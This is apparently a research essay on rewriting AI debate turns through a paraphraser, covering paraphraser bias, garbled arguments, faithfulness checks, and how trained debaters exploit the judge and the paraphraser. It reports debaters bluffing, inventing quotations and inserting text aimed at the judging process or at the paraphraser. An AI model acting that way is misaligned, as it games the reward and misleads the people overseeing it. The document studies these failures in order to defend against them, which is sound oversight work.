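Here *m* is the weight on the original opinion, and *ν* is the neutral point, the opinion that rewriting leaves unchanged. Suppose *m* is 0.8 and two debaters start at 0.9 and 0.1. If *ν* is 0.5, they move to 0.82 and 0.18, a shift of 0.08 each. If *ν* is 0.7, they move to 0.86 and 0.22, so the debater arguing against shifts three times as far as the one arguing in favour. A paraphraser can therefore moderate both debaters and still favour one side if its neutral point is not 0.5.

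Rewriting also makes texts more alike. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, it did so on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers rated, partly because weak writing changed most. Writers who had seemed unusually unsure gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those who had seemed very confident gained only 2.6. A debate paraphraser is meant to even out confidence, but the weakest paragraphs also gained most in clarity and apparent informativeness. A paraphraser that had this effect would help the debater with less to say, whichever side the paraphraser itself agreed with.

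### Measuring tilt

Let *s* be the judge's support for the side a turn defends, measured as the probability that the judge gives that side. The judge reads the same debate twice, once with the original turn and once with the restyled one, and everything else stays the same. The change is:

Δ = *s*(restyled) − *s*(original)

Tilt is the average change when the paraphraser agrees with the side, minus the average change when it disagrees:

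*T* = mean(Δ | agrees) − mean(Δ | disagrees)

Subtracting one average from the other removes effects that apply to both sides. If every debater loses four points when bluster is deleted, *T* is still zero.

The two groups of arguments also have to be equally good, or researchers will mistake a difference in quality for bias. Matched pairs solve this by using the same form of argument for opposite conclusions. For example, "The trial rules out a benefit above 3 percentage points, unless dropout differed between arms" becomes an argument for the treatment if "above" changes to "below". Researchers first ask the paraphraser for its own view on each question, using several wordings, and keep the questions it answers consistently. They can add pairs about an invented drug, on which it should have no opinion, to check that rewriting preserves both versions equally well.

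The figures in this example are invented. The paraphraser thinks that the treatment fails and that the price-adding function has a bug.

| Side the turn defends | Paraphraser's view | Support with original | Support with restyled turn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment fails | Agrees | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| The treatment works | Disagrees | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| The function has a bug | Agrees | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.01 |
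| The function is correct | Disagrees | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.05 |

The average change is −0.015 when the paraphraser agrees and −0.07 when it disagrees, so *T* is 0.055. Rewriting lowered support for every side, but by an average of 5.5 points more for the disfavoured side. Two pairs are far too few to establish this difference. If changes for single turns are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.2, about 106 pairs are needed for a tilt of 0.055 to be twice its standard error.

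The choice of judge can change the result. When Kochelka and colleagues replaced their main judge model with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the apparent penalty for altered facts rose from 0.049 to 0.177 on the same sentences. Human checks showed that the second judge was less reliable. A tilt test should therefore use the judge that will decide the real debates, since its reaction to the wording is what can affect their outcome. People should also read a sample of the pairs to check whether the wording actually changed in one side's favour.

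### When the judge shares the mistake

A paraphraser's bias does the most harm when the judge shares its false belief, because it weakens the arguments that debate relies on to correct the judge. Suppose the judge gives the true answer a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. An argument that multiplies the odds by 6 raises this to 60%, and the true side wins. If the paraphraser also doubts the true answer and weakens the argument so that it multiplies the odds by only 3, the judge ends at 43% and chooses the wrong side.

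When the paraphraser and the judge share a true belief, tilt weakens the false side's argument, but the judge was probably going to reject that argument anyway. This makes tilt easy to miss in testing, because developers test on questions with known answers, and a capable paraphraser will get most of those right. If it is right on 90% of them, tilt helps the true side in 90% of the debates, and the judge's accuracy may well rise. The developer might take this as proof that neutral rewriting works, when the paraphraser's opinion is influencing the verdict. Developers should therefore report results separately for the questions that the paraphraser gets wrong.

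### Remedies and their weaknesses

Hiding the question from the paraphraser is the easiest remedy, but it probably won't remove the bias. When Tsirtsis and colleagues asked models to improve posts, the models shifted opinions even though the prompts didn't mention the topic or an opposing view. Hiding the opposing turn stops the paraphraser from using one debater's points to fix or undermine the other's, but some replies are unclear without it.

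Using several paraphrasers from different families reduces bias only if their biases differ. Suppose they all share a tilt of 0.04, and each also has an individual tilt that varies with a standard deviation of 0.03. Averaging over four paraphrasers halves the individual part to 0.015 but leaves the shared 0.04 unchanged. The shared part seems to be large. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases across families, and Röttger and colleagues found no quality that two models significantly distorted in opposite directions. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reports that most leading models lean left on polarised topics, though it criticises the methods of many of the studies it relies on.

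*When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left, centre and right-leaning articles to summarise. Llama 3's summaries leaned right. Summaries from the smaller Qwen2.5 models leaned left, while those from the largest shifted to the centre-right. A developer could pair models with opposite leanings, but would first have to measure each model's leaning on each subject, because a model's family and size don't reliably predict it.

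Rewriting both debaters' turns in one call lets the paraphraser apply the same standard to each. If it changes "proves" to "indicates" for Debater A, it can make the same change for Debater B. However, the call also contains the whole disagreement, which makes it easier for the paraphraser to judge who is right and slant the rewrite toward that side. It may also try to be fair by making two unequal arguments look equally strong.

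Measuring the paraphraser's average tilt and subtracting it doesn't reliably correct the bias, because the bias varies by topic, as the table of reversed posts shows. With an average tilt of 0.055, the system would add 5.5 points to the side the paraphraser disagrees with. If the real tilt is 0.11 on half the topics and zero on the rest, that correction is wrong on every topic. It also can't restore a reason that the judge never understood because the paraphraser had made it unclear.

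Telling the paraphraser to preserve the debater's position doesn't seem to be enough. When Röttger and colleagues added a 113-word instruction to do this, the extremity added by the AI fell only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, which could be due to chance. Generating several drafts and selecting one worked better. They trained one model to predict how extreme readers would find each draft and another to predict how extreme readers would find the writer's own paragraph, then chose the draft whose score was closest to the paragraph's. This cut the added extremity by 54.6%, but the drafts were less confident and less clear than the usual AI versions, and writers liked them less. A debate system can accept the loss of confidence, but not much loss of clarity. The predicting models could also have the same bias as the paraphraser, which would lead the system to select the drafts it most needs to reject.

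Developers should also test the house style itself, since a single rule can make the paraphraser favour one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined the instructions for a feature on the social network X that uses the AI model Grok to explain posts. Grok supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-choice ones. The researchers removed each of the four guidelines in turn, and the bias was no longer statistically significant without the one that encouraged "challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". A rule against loaded words could also favour one side if the paraphraser classes more of the other side's ordinary vocabulary as loaded. Rerunning the matched pairs with each rule removed in turn would show which rule is responsible, and rewording a rule is much easier than changing a model's opinions.

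## When the debaters are more capable than the paraphraser

Even a paraphraser that favours neither side can damage an argument it doesn't understand. This is more likely when the paraphraser is a trusted model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) explain in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* that researchers typically trust a model because they think it is too weak to hide harmful goals from safety tests. But debate is for questions on which the debaters know more than their overseers, so the models that are easiest to trust with the rewriting are often the least able to follow the arguments.

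A more capable paraphraser would understand more of the debaters' arguments, but developers would have less reason to trust it. If it secretly favoured one answer, it could slant dozens of small wording choices, and a weaker checker might miss them all.

The judge is usually a weak model too, so a weak paraphraser may not always make the judging worse. Losing an argument in the rewriting matters little if the judge couldn't have followed it anyway. But the paraphraser can also lose arguments that the judge would have followed. Suppose each model can follow 90% of the arguments. If they fail on the same ones, 90% still get through, but if their failures are independent, only 81% do. A paraphraser from the judge's own model family would probably fail on more of the same arguments as the judge, which is one reason against using an outside model to hide authorship.

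The problem also depends on how much the paraphraser rewrites. A model can remove the bold type from a proof it doesn't understand, but it can't reliably restate that proof as a list of claims and reasons.

### How an argument gets garbled

A paraphraser that can't follow an argument can't tell which sentence the rest depends on, and may delete a difficult step as padding.

Models tend to neglect the difficult steps when they write proofs. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for generating mathematical proofs, found that models often skipped over the hard part with phrases like "clearly, X holds" and explained the routine parts in too much detail. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), some weaker models that couldn't complete a proof wrote only a very short outline. A paraphraser should do better, because the debater has already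 written the hard step and the paraphraser only has to keep it. But if the paraphraser shortens a turn, it is especially likely to lose a step it doesn't understand.

The paraphraser can also merge cases that the debater distinguished. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) describes a program that gave the right output for every *n* from 1 upwards but the wrong one for *n* = 0. The critic correctly pointed out that it failed for *n* = 0. A careless paraphraser might write that the program "fails for small values of *n*". The judge could then try *n* = 1, get the right output and reject the critic's objection.

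Replacing a precise objection with a generic one may do the most damage. In another of their examples, a program had to build a tree (a structure in which every node except the root hangs from one other node) with *n* nodes. The sizes of all its subtrees had to add up to a given number *s*. The program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which comes from hanging all the other nodes directly from the root. The critic stated this minimum and gave a failing case, *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, where the smallest possible total is 5. The judge had accepted the program without the critic's help. After reading the critique, it worked out the minimum itself, traced the failing case and changed its verdict.

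A paraphraser that missed the point might write, "The program's check is too weak and accepts some impossible requests." This is true and neutral in tone but useless to the judge, who would have to find such a request alone. Locking the formula and the numbers would keep 2*n* − 1 and the failing case in the text, but the paraphraser could still lose the explanation of how they show that the program is wrong.

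### The advantage that rewriting must not destroy

These examples come from the experiment with five pairings of a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and the critic could agree or disagree with that answer. The critic was therefore closer to a reviewer than to a debater who must defend an assigned side.

The researchers compared debate with consultancy, using the model that had proposed the answer as the consultant. They measured the judge's performance with macro-F1, which averages its scores for identifying right answers and for identifying wrong ones. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict and recorded how often it had checked the answer itself.

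| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the judge was given a simpler prompt, so the exact figures depend on the instructions. Elasky and colleagues also found that every debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, even in the two pairings where debate didn't help. Skill at checking is therefore useful only if the critic is also better at it than the judge.

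In the three successful pairings, a judge who had read the critic's objections scored within three points of the critic. The judge gained nearly all of the critic's advantage, so a paraphraser could lose a lot of it. Suppose the judge is right 70% of the time alone and 86% with the critic's help. If the paraphraser makes a quarter of the critic's useful objections too vague to check, and the judge then relies on its own opinion, accuracy falls to 82%. Accuracy could fall further if a garbled objection looks wrong and makes the judge more confident in a bad answer.

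Garbling would also tend to make the judge endorse wrong answers, which is the more harmful kind of error. In the successful pairings, debate reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed by 7.3 to 10 points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right ones. A paraphraser that blurs the critic's objections would undo some of that reduction. In debates about code, it could also put the critic at a disadvantage, because the system leaves the proposed program unchanged but rewrites the critic's explanation of what is wrong with it.

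It isn't clear whether a debater could use a later turn to repair an argument that the paraphraser had garbled. Removing the rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts in the successful pairings, so most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. But the judge had read that message in its original wording, and rebuttals might matter more when the first message has been garbled.

In the *n* = 0 example, the judge rejected the critic's point with high confidence even when it read the critic's own wording. It had first written out a table of checks in which it treated the program as having a special rule for *n* = 0 that wasn't in the code.

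### Do rewritten explanations stay useful?

Most of the evidence on weaker models rewriting stronger models' reasoning comes from training experiments. Prasanna and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B paraphrase a stronger model's answers, including long solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, then trained Llama on the paraphrases. Llama solved 77% of a set of test problems after training on the original answers, but only 53% after training on paraphrases it had written in one pass. Its one-pass paraphrases of the long solutions were often much shorter than the originals. When it paraphrased the answers in chunks of roughly 1,400 characters, it solved 73%.

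This is another reason to rewrite a debate turn by turn. A 150-word turn is only about 900 characters, so the paraphraser should be less likely to shorten it than a solution several pages long. The test scores are less relevant to debate, because they measure how much a model learned from the text, not whether a judge could follow it.

Other experiments show that a paraphrase's usefulness for training can differ widely from its accuracy. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reworded models' written reasoning to make it less useful for training another model while keeping its information for human readers. In *Shape of Thought*, a model paraphrased reasoning written by people, which brought it closer to the model's own style, and training on the new version gave better results. Familiar wording seems to help a model learn, whether or not the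 paraphrase is more accurate.

Shorter explanations aren't always worse either. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) compared detailed reasoning with summaries by models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and found little difference in their value for training. The researchers suggest that extra detail may stop mattering once a text contains a minimum amount of reasoning. In a debate, however, the missing detail may be the exact point in dispute.

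*When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) used a more direct measure. A model rewrote written reasoning with different amounts of restructuring, and another model checked whether each version still reached the original answer. Overall, 89.5% did on one set of problems and 95.2% on another. The figures were 94% and 99% with the lightest restructuring, and 86% and 93% when the rewriting replaced the whole framework of the argument. The results in between were uneven, but they broadly favour light rewriting. This test would be easy to pass in a debate, because the paraphraser can usually tell which side a turn supports and could state the right conclusion even if it lost the reason for it.

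### A comprehension test for the paraphraser

A better test would cover the middle of the argument. The paraphraser would answer several questions about the original turn before the system uses its rewrite. The questions below are for the critic's objection to the tree-building program.

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| What is wrong with the program? | It rejects a request only if *s* is below *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. |
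| Does the objection apply to *n* = 4 and *s* = 6? | Yes. The program accepts the request, but the smallest possible total is 7. |
| Does it apply to *n* = 4 and *s* = 7? | No. A tree with that total exists. |
| If the smallest possible total were *n*, would the objection still work? | No. The program would then reject every total that is too small. |

The questions about new cases are the most useful because the paraphraser can't answer them by copying a sentence. The last question tests whether the paraphraser can identify which step the objection depends on. For arguments without numbers, the questions could be about which evidence supports a claim or which fact would refute it.

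A weak model may not understand the turn well enough to write these questions. The debater understands it, but might write misleading questions if a failed test would help it win. A separate copy of the debater's model, whose reward doesn't depend on the verdict, could write them instead. Developers would still have to check a sample of the questions, because this copy is no more trusted than the debater.

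The test also needs enough questions. If there are five and the pass mark is four, a paraphraser that answers 95% of questions correctly would pass about 98% of the time, and one that answers 60% correctly would pass about 34% of the time. With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, the better paraphraser would pass about 99% of the time and the weaker one about 17%. Passing should also require correct answers to the questions about the step that decides the argument, because a paraphraser could otherwise pass on the easy ones.

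If the paraphraser fails, the safest response is to strip the layout, remove insults and intensifiers on a fixed list, and leave the rest of the turn unchanged. The judge then sees more of the debater's style but gets the whole argument. However, debaters in training could learn to write obscurely to avoid a full rewrite. Treating both debaters' turns in that round the same way reduces this incentive, though the debater with the more persuasive prose would still benefit. Developers should watch whether the failure rate rises during training.

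A paraphraser can pass the test by understanding the turn and still rewrite it badly. Elasky and colleagues suggest an audit before anyone uses debate on a new kind of question. The audit uses a small set of questions with known answers to measure whether the critic is better than the judge, then looks at whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Developers could run the same audit on original and restyled objections. If rewriting makes the judge check less often, or removes most of the critic's advantage, the paraphraser is too weak for those debates.

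### Training against the paraphraser and the judge together

Training rewards a debater according to the judge's verdict on the restyled turns, so it reinforces anything that makes the paraphraser's output more persuasive, whether that is a better argument or wording that triggers a quirk of the paraphraser. The debater doesn't need to know that the paraphraser exists for this to happen.

In experiments by Kenton and colleagues without a paraphraser, this kind of pressure changed how the debaters wrote. With a limit of 150 words, the critic, Bob, began to use bold text and emphatic language. When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, Bob relied mostly on bluffs. He invented quotations, falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and wrote in capitals. In a version where Alice could reply, she also used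 capitals and accused Bob of misconduct.

A paraphraser could remove the bold type, capitals and accusatory tone, and a quotation check could catch the invented quotations. But the false claim about the problem would remain, and so would Bob's habit of finding trivial ambiguities in the question's wording.

Telling the debaters to behave better is unlikely to be enough. In one version of the instructions, Bob was told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only important flaws, but after training he nitpicked just as much as when he was told to attack every solution. This is one of the better arguments for a paraphraser, which doesn't rely on the debaters being willing to write plainly.

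But a paraphraser also gives debaters new ways to gain an unfair advantage. Belem and colleagues found that models often made tentative claims sound more certain. A debater could learn to write "may" where the paraphraser tends to change it to "does", so that the judge reads a stronger claim than the debater made. If the opponent complained, the debater could point to its original wording. Some debaters may also learn to put rhetoric in text that the paraphraser leaves unchanged, such as quotations and code comments.

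### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

A simple model shows how rewriting could improve training. Suppose a debater writes 16 drafts of a turn, as in Khan and colleagues' strongest setup, and the system picks the one expected to persuade the judge most. Each draft's score is the quality of its argument plus the rhetoric that remains after rewriting. Quality and remaining rhetoric are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, and quality has a standard deviation of 1.

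The best of 16 random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. If the rhetoric has a spread of *r*, the chosen draft gains on average:

quality: 1.766 / √(1 + *r*²)

rhetoric: 1.766*r*² / √(1 + *r*²)

Suppose *r* is 1 without rewriting. The chosen draft then gains about 1.25 in both quality and rhetoric. If rewriting reduces *r* to 0.5, the gains are about 1.58 in quality and 0.40 in rhetoric. Making rhetoric less effective therefore reduces the rhetoric in the chosen draft and also leads the system to choose better arguments, because fewer weak drafts win on style.

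The calculation assumes that rewriting doesn't change the quality of any argument. But a weak paraphraser would garble some drafts and accidentally improve others. The table treats these errors as a third random amount in the score.

| Rewriting | Spread of surviving rhetoric | Spread of errors | Gain in quality | Gain in rhetoric | Gain from lucky errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
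| Accurate | 0.5 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Some garbling | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Heavy garbling | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.94 |

When the paraphraser garbles drafts heavily, the chosen draft is no better argued than it would be without any rewriting. Much of its score comes from paraphrasing mistakes that happened to help it. In training, the debater would then learn to write drafts that the paraphraser misstates in the debater's favor.

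Other assumptions in the model may not hold. Good arguments and good rhetoric may go together, because a debater that reasons clearly often writes clearly. The gain also disappears if the system scores the original drafts, because rewriting the winner afterwards doesn't change which argument won. "Quality" here means only the strength of the argument, and a debater assigned a false answer may use a stronger argument to mislead the judge more effectively.

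### How continued training could undo the gain

The calculation covers a single choice between drafts, but training repeats that choice many times. If every round had the same effect, the debater would gain 0.40 in surviving rhetoric each time. After a little over three rounds, it would have gained as much as it would in one round without rewriting. Its arguments would have improved much more by then than in that one round, so rewriting would still have helped, but it would only have slowed the growth of rhetoric.

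The debater may also find new kinds of rhetoric that the paraphraser doesn't remove. If this raises *r* from 0.5 back to 1, selection again rewards rhetoric as much as quality.

Another problem arises when the debater runs out of better arguments. Suppose all 16 drafts already make nearly the best case for the assigned answer, so the spread of quality falls to 0.25, while *r* stays at 0.5. The chosen draft then gains about 0.20 in quality and 0.79 in rhetoric. The paraphraser works as well as before, but most of the remaining differences between drafts are rhetorical. A debater defending a false answer is especially likely to have this problem, since it may have few good arguments to find.

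Better arguments may also be harder to learn than better rhetoric. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with access to the correct answers and rewarded him for persuading the judge of the truth. He learned to do this only slowly, though he could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones himself. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its feedback too noisy.

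Selection can go wrong even without training. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied model judges without a reference answer and found the same pattern when a system only chose the best of several drafts in code and competition mathematics. Zhou also shows that the gap between convincing and correct answers can be at most one minus the model's accuracy. The limit is therefore 10 points for a model that is right 90% of the time and 60 points for one that is right 40% of the time. This suggests the danger is greatest on hard questions, where developers would most like to use debate.

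### Text addressed to the paraphraser

A debater may also write text meant to influence the paraphraser instead of the judge. Language models follow instructions written in ordinary prose, as debate turns are, so the paraphraser may not always distinguish the argument from instructions about how to rewrite it. The rewritten turn could then break the house style or misrepresent the debater's case.

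Debaters can learn to do this without anyone intending it. In the version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment without Bob, Alice learned to add text aimed at the judging process instead of the mathematics. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such text. The experiment had no paraphraser, but a system that rewards persuasion could encourage similar text wherever a model reads the debater's words.

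The basic defence is to treat each turn strictly as data. The paraphraser should follow only the developers' instructions and receive each turn separately, marked as material to rewrite. It should have no tools, no memory of earlier debates and no way to affect the verdict except through the restyled turn. The checker needs the same protection, because it also reads the original. If a turn contains text about how to process the turn, the system can delete that text and penalise the debater, unless the debate is about such text.

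These measures limit the damage but don't guarantee that the paraphraser will treat the debater's turn as data rather than as instructions. Even a paraphraser that can access only the turn can be misled into changing the argument, so developers also need ways to detect whether debaters are learning to exploit it.

### Making the paraphraser harder to exploit

Rotating paraphrasers between debates makes some tricks less effective on average. Suppose a trick raises a debater's chance of winning by 8 percentage points, but works on only one paraphraser. If the system chooses at random among four paraphrasers for each debate, the average advantage falls to 2 points. Every model in the rotation has to pass the comprehension test, because adding weak models for variety would garble more arguments.

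A trick that works on all four keeps its full 8 points. In a related case, Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven model judges, including mixed panels, and none of their ways of combining the judges significantly improved accuracy. Judging and paraphrasing are different tasks, so this result may not carry over to paraphrasers.

Developers should also keep at least one paraphraser out of training and use it only for evaluation. Suppose false answers win 30% of debates with either paraphraser before training, but afterwards win 38% with the training paraphraser and 31% with the held-out one. Most of the increase disappears when the paraphraser changes, so the debaters have probably learned to exploit the one they trained with. If false answers instead win 38% with both, the debaters may have learned tricks that work on every paraphraser, or on the judge.

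Arnesen and colleagues measured a debater's skill by its win rate against versions from other stages of training, and compared this with the judge's accuracy. Developers could track both measures over time, once with the training paraphraser and once with the held-out one. If skill rises but accuracy starts to fall only with the training paraphraser, they should stop and read the transcripts. When they don't know the right answers, they can at least track how often changing the paraphraser changes the verdict. They shouldn't rely on the held-out paraphraser too often to choose between training runs, because they would then be selecting debaters that suit it.

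Developers can also train the judge to depend less on wording. If the judge is a reward model, meaning a model trained to score text so that the score can serve as a reward, its training can penalise it for scoring two paraphrases of the same turn differently:

loss = verdict error + *λ*(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>)²

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the two scores, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. If the judge gives one version 0.7 and the other 0.5, the penalty is 0.04*λ*. The formula must keep the verdict error, because without it a judge that gave every turn the same score would have no penalty.

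This method is risky if the paraphrases don't mean the same thing. If the objection is that the program fails at *n* = 0 in one version and for small values of *n* in the other, the judge learns to ignore the difference. The training set should therefore also contain pairs with almost identical wording but different meanings, and the judge should be rewarded for telling them apart. A weak paraphraser can't reliably produce these examples, but developers can prepare them before training begins, when there is time to use stronger models and have experts check the results. They can't do this for every turn of a live debate.

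## Checking that a rewritten argument is faithful

Checking that a rewrite is faithful requires comparing it with the original, because a comprehension test can show only that the paraphraser understood the turn. The main tool is an entailment check, in which a model decides whether one text supports a claim taken from the other. Debaters can also report mistakes in the rewrites of their own turns, and developers can plant errors to find out how many go undetected.

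### Testing claims in both directions

The automatic check has four steps.

1. Split the original turn and the restyled turn into single claims, with the same instructions for both.
2. Test whether the restyled turn supports each original claim. A claim that fails has gone missing or become weaker.
3. Test whether the original turn supports each restyled claim. A claim that fails is new or has become stronger.
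4. Compare the links between the claims.

Steps 2 and 3 each give a ratio:

retention = original claims that the restyled turn supports / all original claims

support = restyled claims that the original turn supports / all restyled claims

The support ratio is a common measure of faithfulness. The version in *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) also has the model quote the source sentence supporting each claim it accepts, so a person can quickly see where the model went wrong.

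Suppose the paraphraser turns Debater A's argument about the medical trial into this:

> The trial (n = 412) rules out a benefit above 3 percentage points. The '12% relative reduction' is therefore chance variation.

| Text | Claim | Does the other text support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The trial had 412 participants. | Yes |
| Original | Unless dropout differed between arms, the trial almost certainly rules out a benefit above 3 points. | Yes |
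| Original | Debater B cites a 12% relative reduction. | No |
| Original | That reduction is chance variation. | Yes |
| Restyled | The trial had 412 participants. | Yes |
| Restyled | The trial rules out a benefit above 3 points. | No |
| Restyled | The 12% relative reduction is chance variation. | Yes |

Retention is 3/4, or 0.75, and support is 2/3, or about 0.67.

Dropping "almost certainly" and "unless" doesn't lower retention. The flat claim that the trial rules out the benefit implies the weaker, conditional claim, so the original claim counts as kept. Retention would have been 1 if the paraphraser had also kept the words "that Debater B cites". The error shows up only in a check of whether the original supports the restyled claim, which it doesn't. A check that only looks for missing content would therefore miss the most common kind of drift.

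The ratios also depend on how the arguments are split into claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires each claim to make sense alone and to keep the meaning it had in context. Listing "the trial rules out a benefit above 3 points" as one of Debater A's original claims would break this rule, because the claim would lose its condition before the comparison began. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. The paper's example is a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York, which could be divided until one of the claims is that California exists. *CREDENCE* (2026) adds a rule against near-duplicate claims, which matters here because duplicates would make the same success or failure count twice.

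Splitting an argument into separate claims may not make the verdicts more accurate. When *MiniCheck* (2024) tested this, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 0.3 points and the paper's own best model lost 1.4, while the number of checks grew two to four times. Splitting is still worth doing in a debate because it shows which claim is wrong, and that information is needed for a retry or an objection.

A paraphraser that returns the turn unchanged scores 1 on both ratios, so a separate test has to confirm that the style changed. The checker also needs a list of permitted deletions, such as insults and greetings. If the house style deletes confidence words, they belong on the list too, or the check will flag nearly every turn.

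### Comparing the links

Both ratios can be perfect even when restyling has broken the argument's logic. Suppose a debater writes "Dropout was equal, so the result is reliable", and the restyled turn reads "The result is reliable, so dropout was equal". Both texts contain the same two claims, but in the restyled version the original conclusion is now evidence for the original premise.

The checker should therefore also list the links between claims, noting which claims support others, which limit others, and which answer the opponent. Some methods already do part of this. The claim-splitting prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model identify the relationships in a sentence before dividing it, and *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) turns explanations written by people and models into graphs of reasoning and aligns them. In Debater A's turn, the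 restyled version drops the original's "unless" and adds a "therefore".

### What current checkers catch and miss

An early specialised checker, AlignScore (2023), split the source into chunks and scored each sentence of the new text against every chunk. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore then kept the highest score for each sentence and averaged those scores. Averaging suits long summaries better than debates, because a debate's verdict may depend on a single sentence in ten whose meaning has been reversed.

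*MiniCheck* trained small models to check claims, using artificial examples. GPT-4 wrote pairs of sentences that supported a claim only when read together, and the researchers removed one sentence from a pair to leave the claim unsupported. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. Their best model scored 74.7%, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4. It cost one four-hundredth as much as GPT-4.

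Progress on the same benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, has been slow. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report a score of 79.5% for their company's system, which combines three models, and the same score for the best single model as of November 2026. The benchmark has gained a dataset since 2024, so these scores are only roughly comparable with those from 2024.

Faulty labels may explain part of the plateau. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 test collections, including those in LLM-AggreFact, and found 117 with wrong labels and 159 that were ambiguous. After they corrected or removed these, the best checker, OpenAI's o1 with a few worked examples in its prompt, scored 88.7 on macro-F1, a similar measure. o1 is now old, so current models may well do better on clean labels.

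Accuracy varies a lot with the kind of error and the kind of text.

Similarity scores miss lost hedges as well as changed digits. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), hedged and confident versions of a statement had a similarity of 0.90, the same as two equally confident versions. Belem and colleagues planted changes of certainty in controlled examples and found that older scorers, which rate each text separately, did not detect them reliably. Their own method compares the texts side by side in both orders and records a tie if the two orders give opposite answers. A debate checker should make that comparison for every claim, separately from the entailment test. Models tend to remove hedges completely, which makes the loss easier to detect. In *Possible or Definite?* (2026), three models summarising clinical notes kept fewer than half of the uncertain findings uncertain, and most of the failures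 turned a possibility into a definite statement.

**Quantities.** Locking keeps the digits from changing, so the checker should focus on the wording around them. The prompt in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) lists units, conditions, comparisons and words like "approximately" for the model to check, and a debate checker could use the same list.

**Negation.** The benchmark scores are weak evidence of whether a checker would notice a missing "not". *MiniCheck* treats contradicted and unsupported claims as a single category because contradictions are rare in its data. One of the prompts in *CLATTER* (2025) separates them by labelling each part of a claim as supported, contradicted or neutral. Checking debate arguments requires that distinction because a reversed claim is usually worse than an extra detail.

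**Long arguments.** Hobbs and Hinson report that the six best single models on LLM-AggreFact average 77.8% to 79.5%, but score only 63.9% to 67.8% on summaries of full-length news articles. A 150-word debate turn should be easier to check because it is much shorter. Several steps of reasoning make even short texts harder to check. On the hardest collection that Seo and colleagues used, a small specialised checker scored 59.3 and o1 scored 75.1.

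In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified 70.9% of 55 climate claims correctly with the right evidence and 69.1% with none, a difference of one claim. Comparing two versions of a sentence should be easier than judging a scientific claim, but the result suggests that a model checking a rewrite of specialist content may rely on what it learned in training instead of the text it is given.

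The checker's instructions can affect whether it catches true details that the paraphraser added. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, had models check answers to factual questions against a reference answer. A model told to look for support in the reference would flag a true detail that the reference lacked, while a model told to look for falsehoods would let it pass. Flagging true details was a mistake in that study because the goal was correct answers, but a checker of rewritten debate arguments should flag them, since a paraphraser that adds a true fact may have fixed a flaw in the debater's argument. The instructions should therefore say that the truth of a claim is irrelevant.

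Central claims may be the hardest to check. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on claims about misleading social media posts in Japan. All six were less accurate on claims that answered the question directly than on supplementary ones, and the overall scores did not show this gap. A debate checker could also be less accurate on the disputed claims than it is on average.

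### Why many flags will be false alarms

Even an accurate check produces many false alarms if most turns are sound. Suppose 60 of 1,000 restyled turns are distorted, and a check catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 940. It would flag 54 distorted turns and 47 sound ones, so only 54 of its 101 flags would be right.

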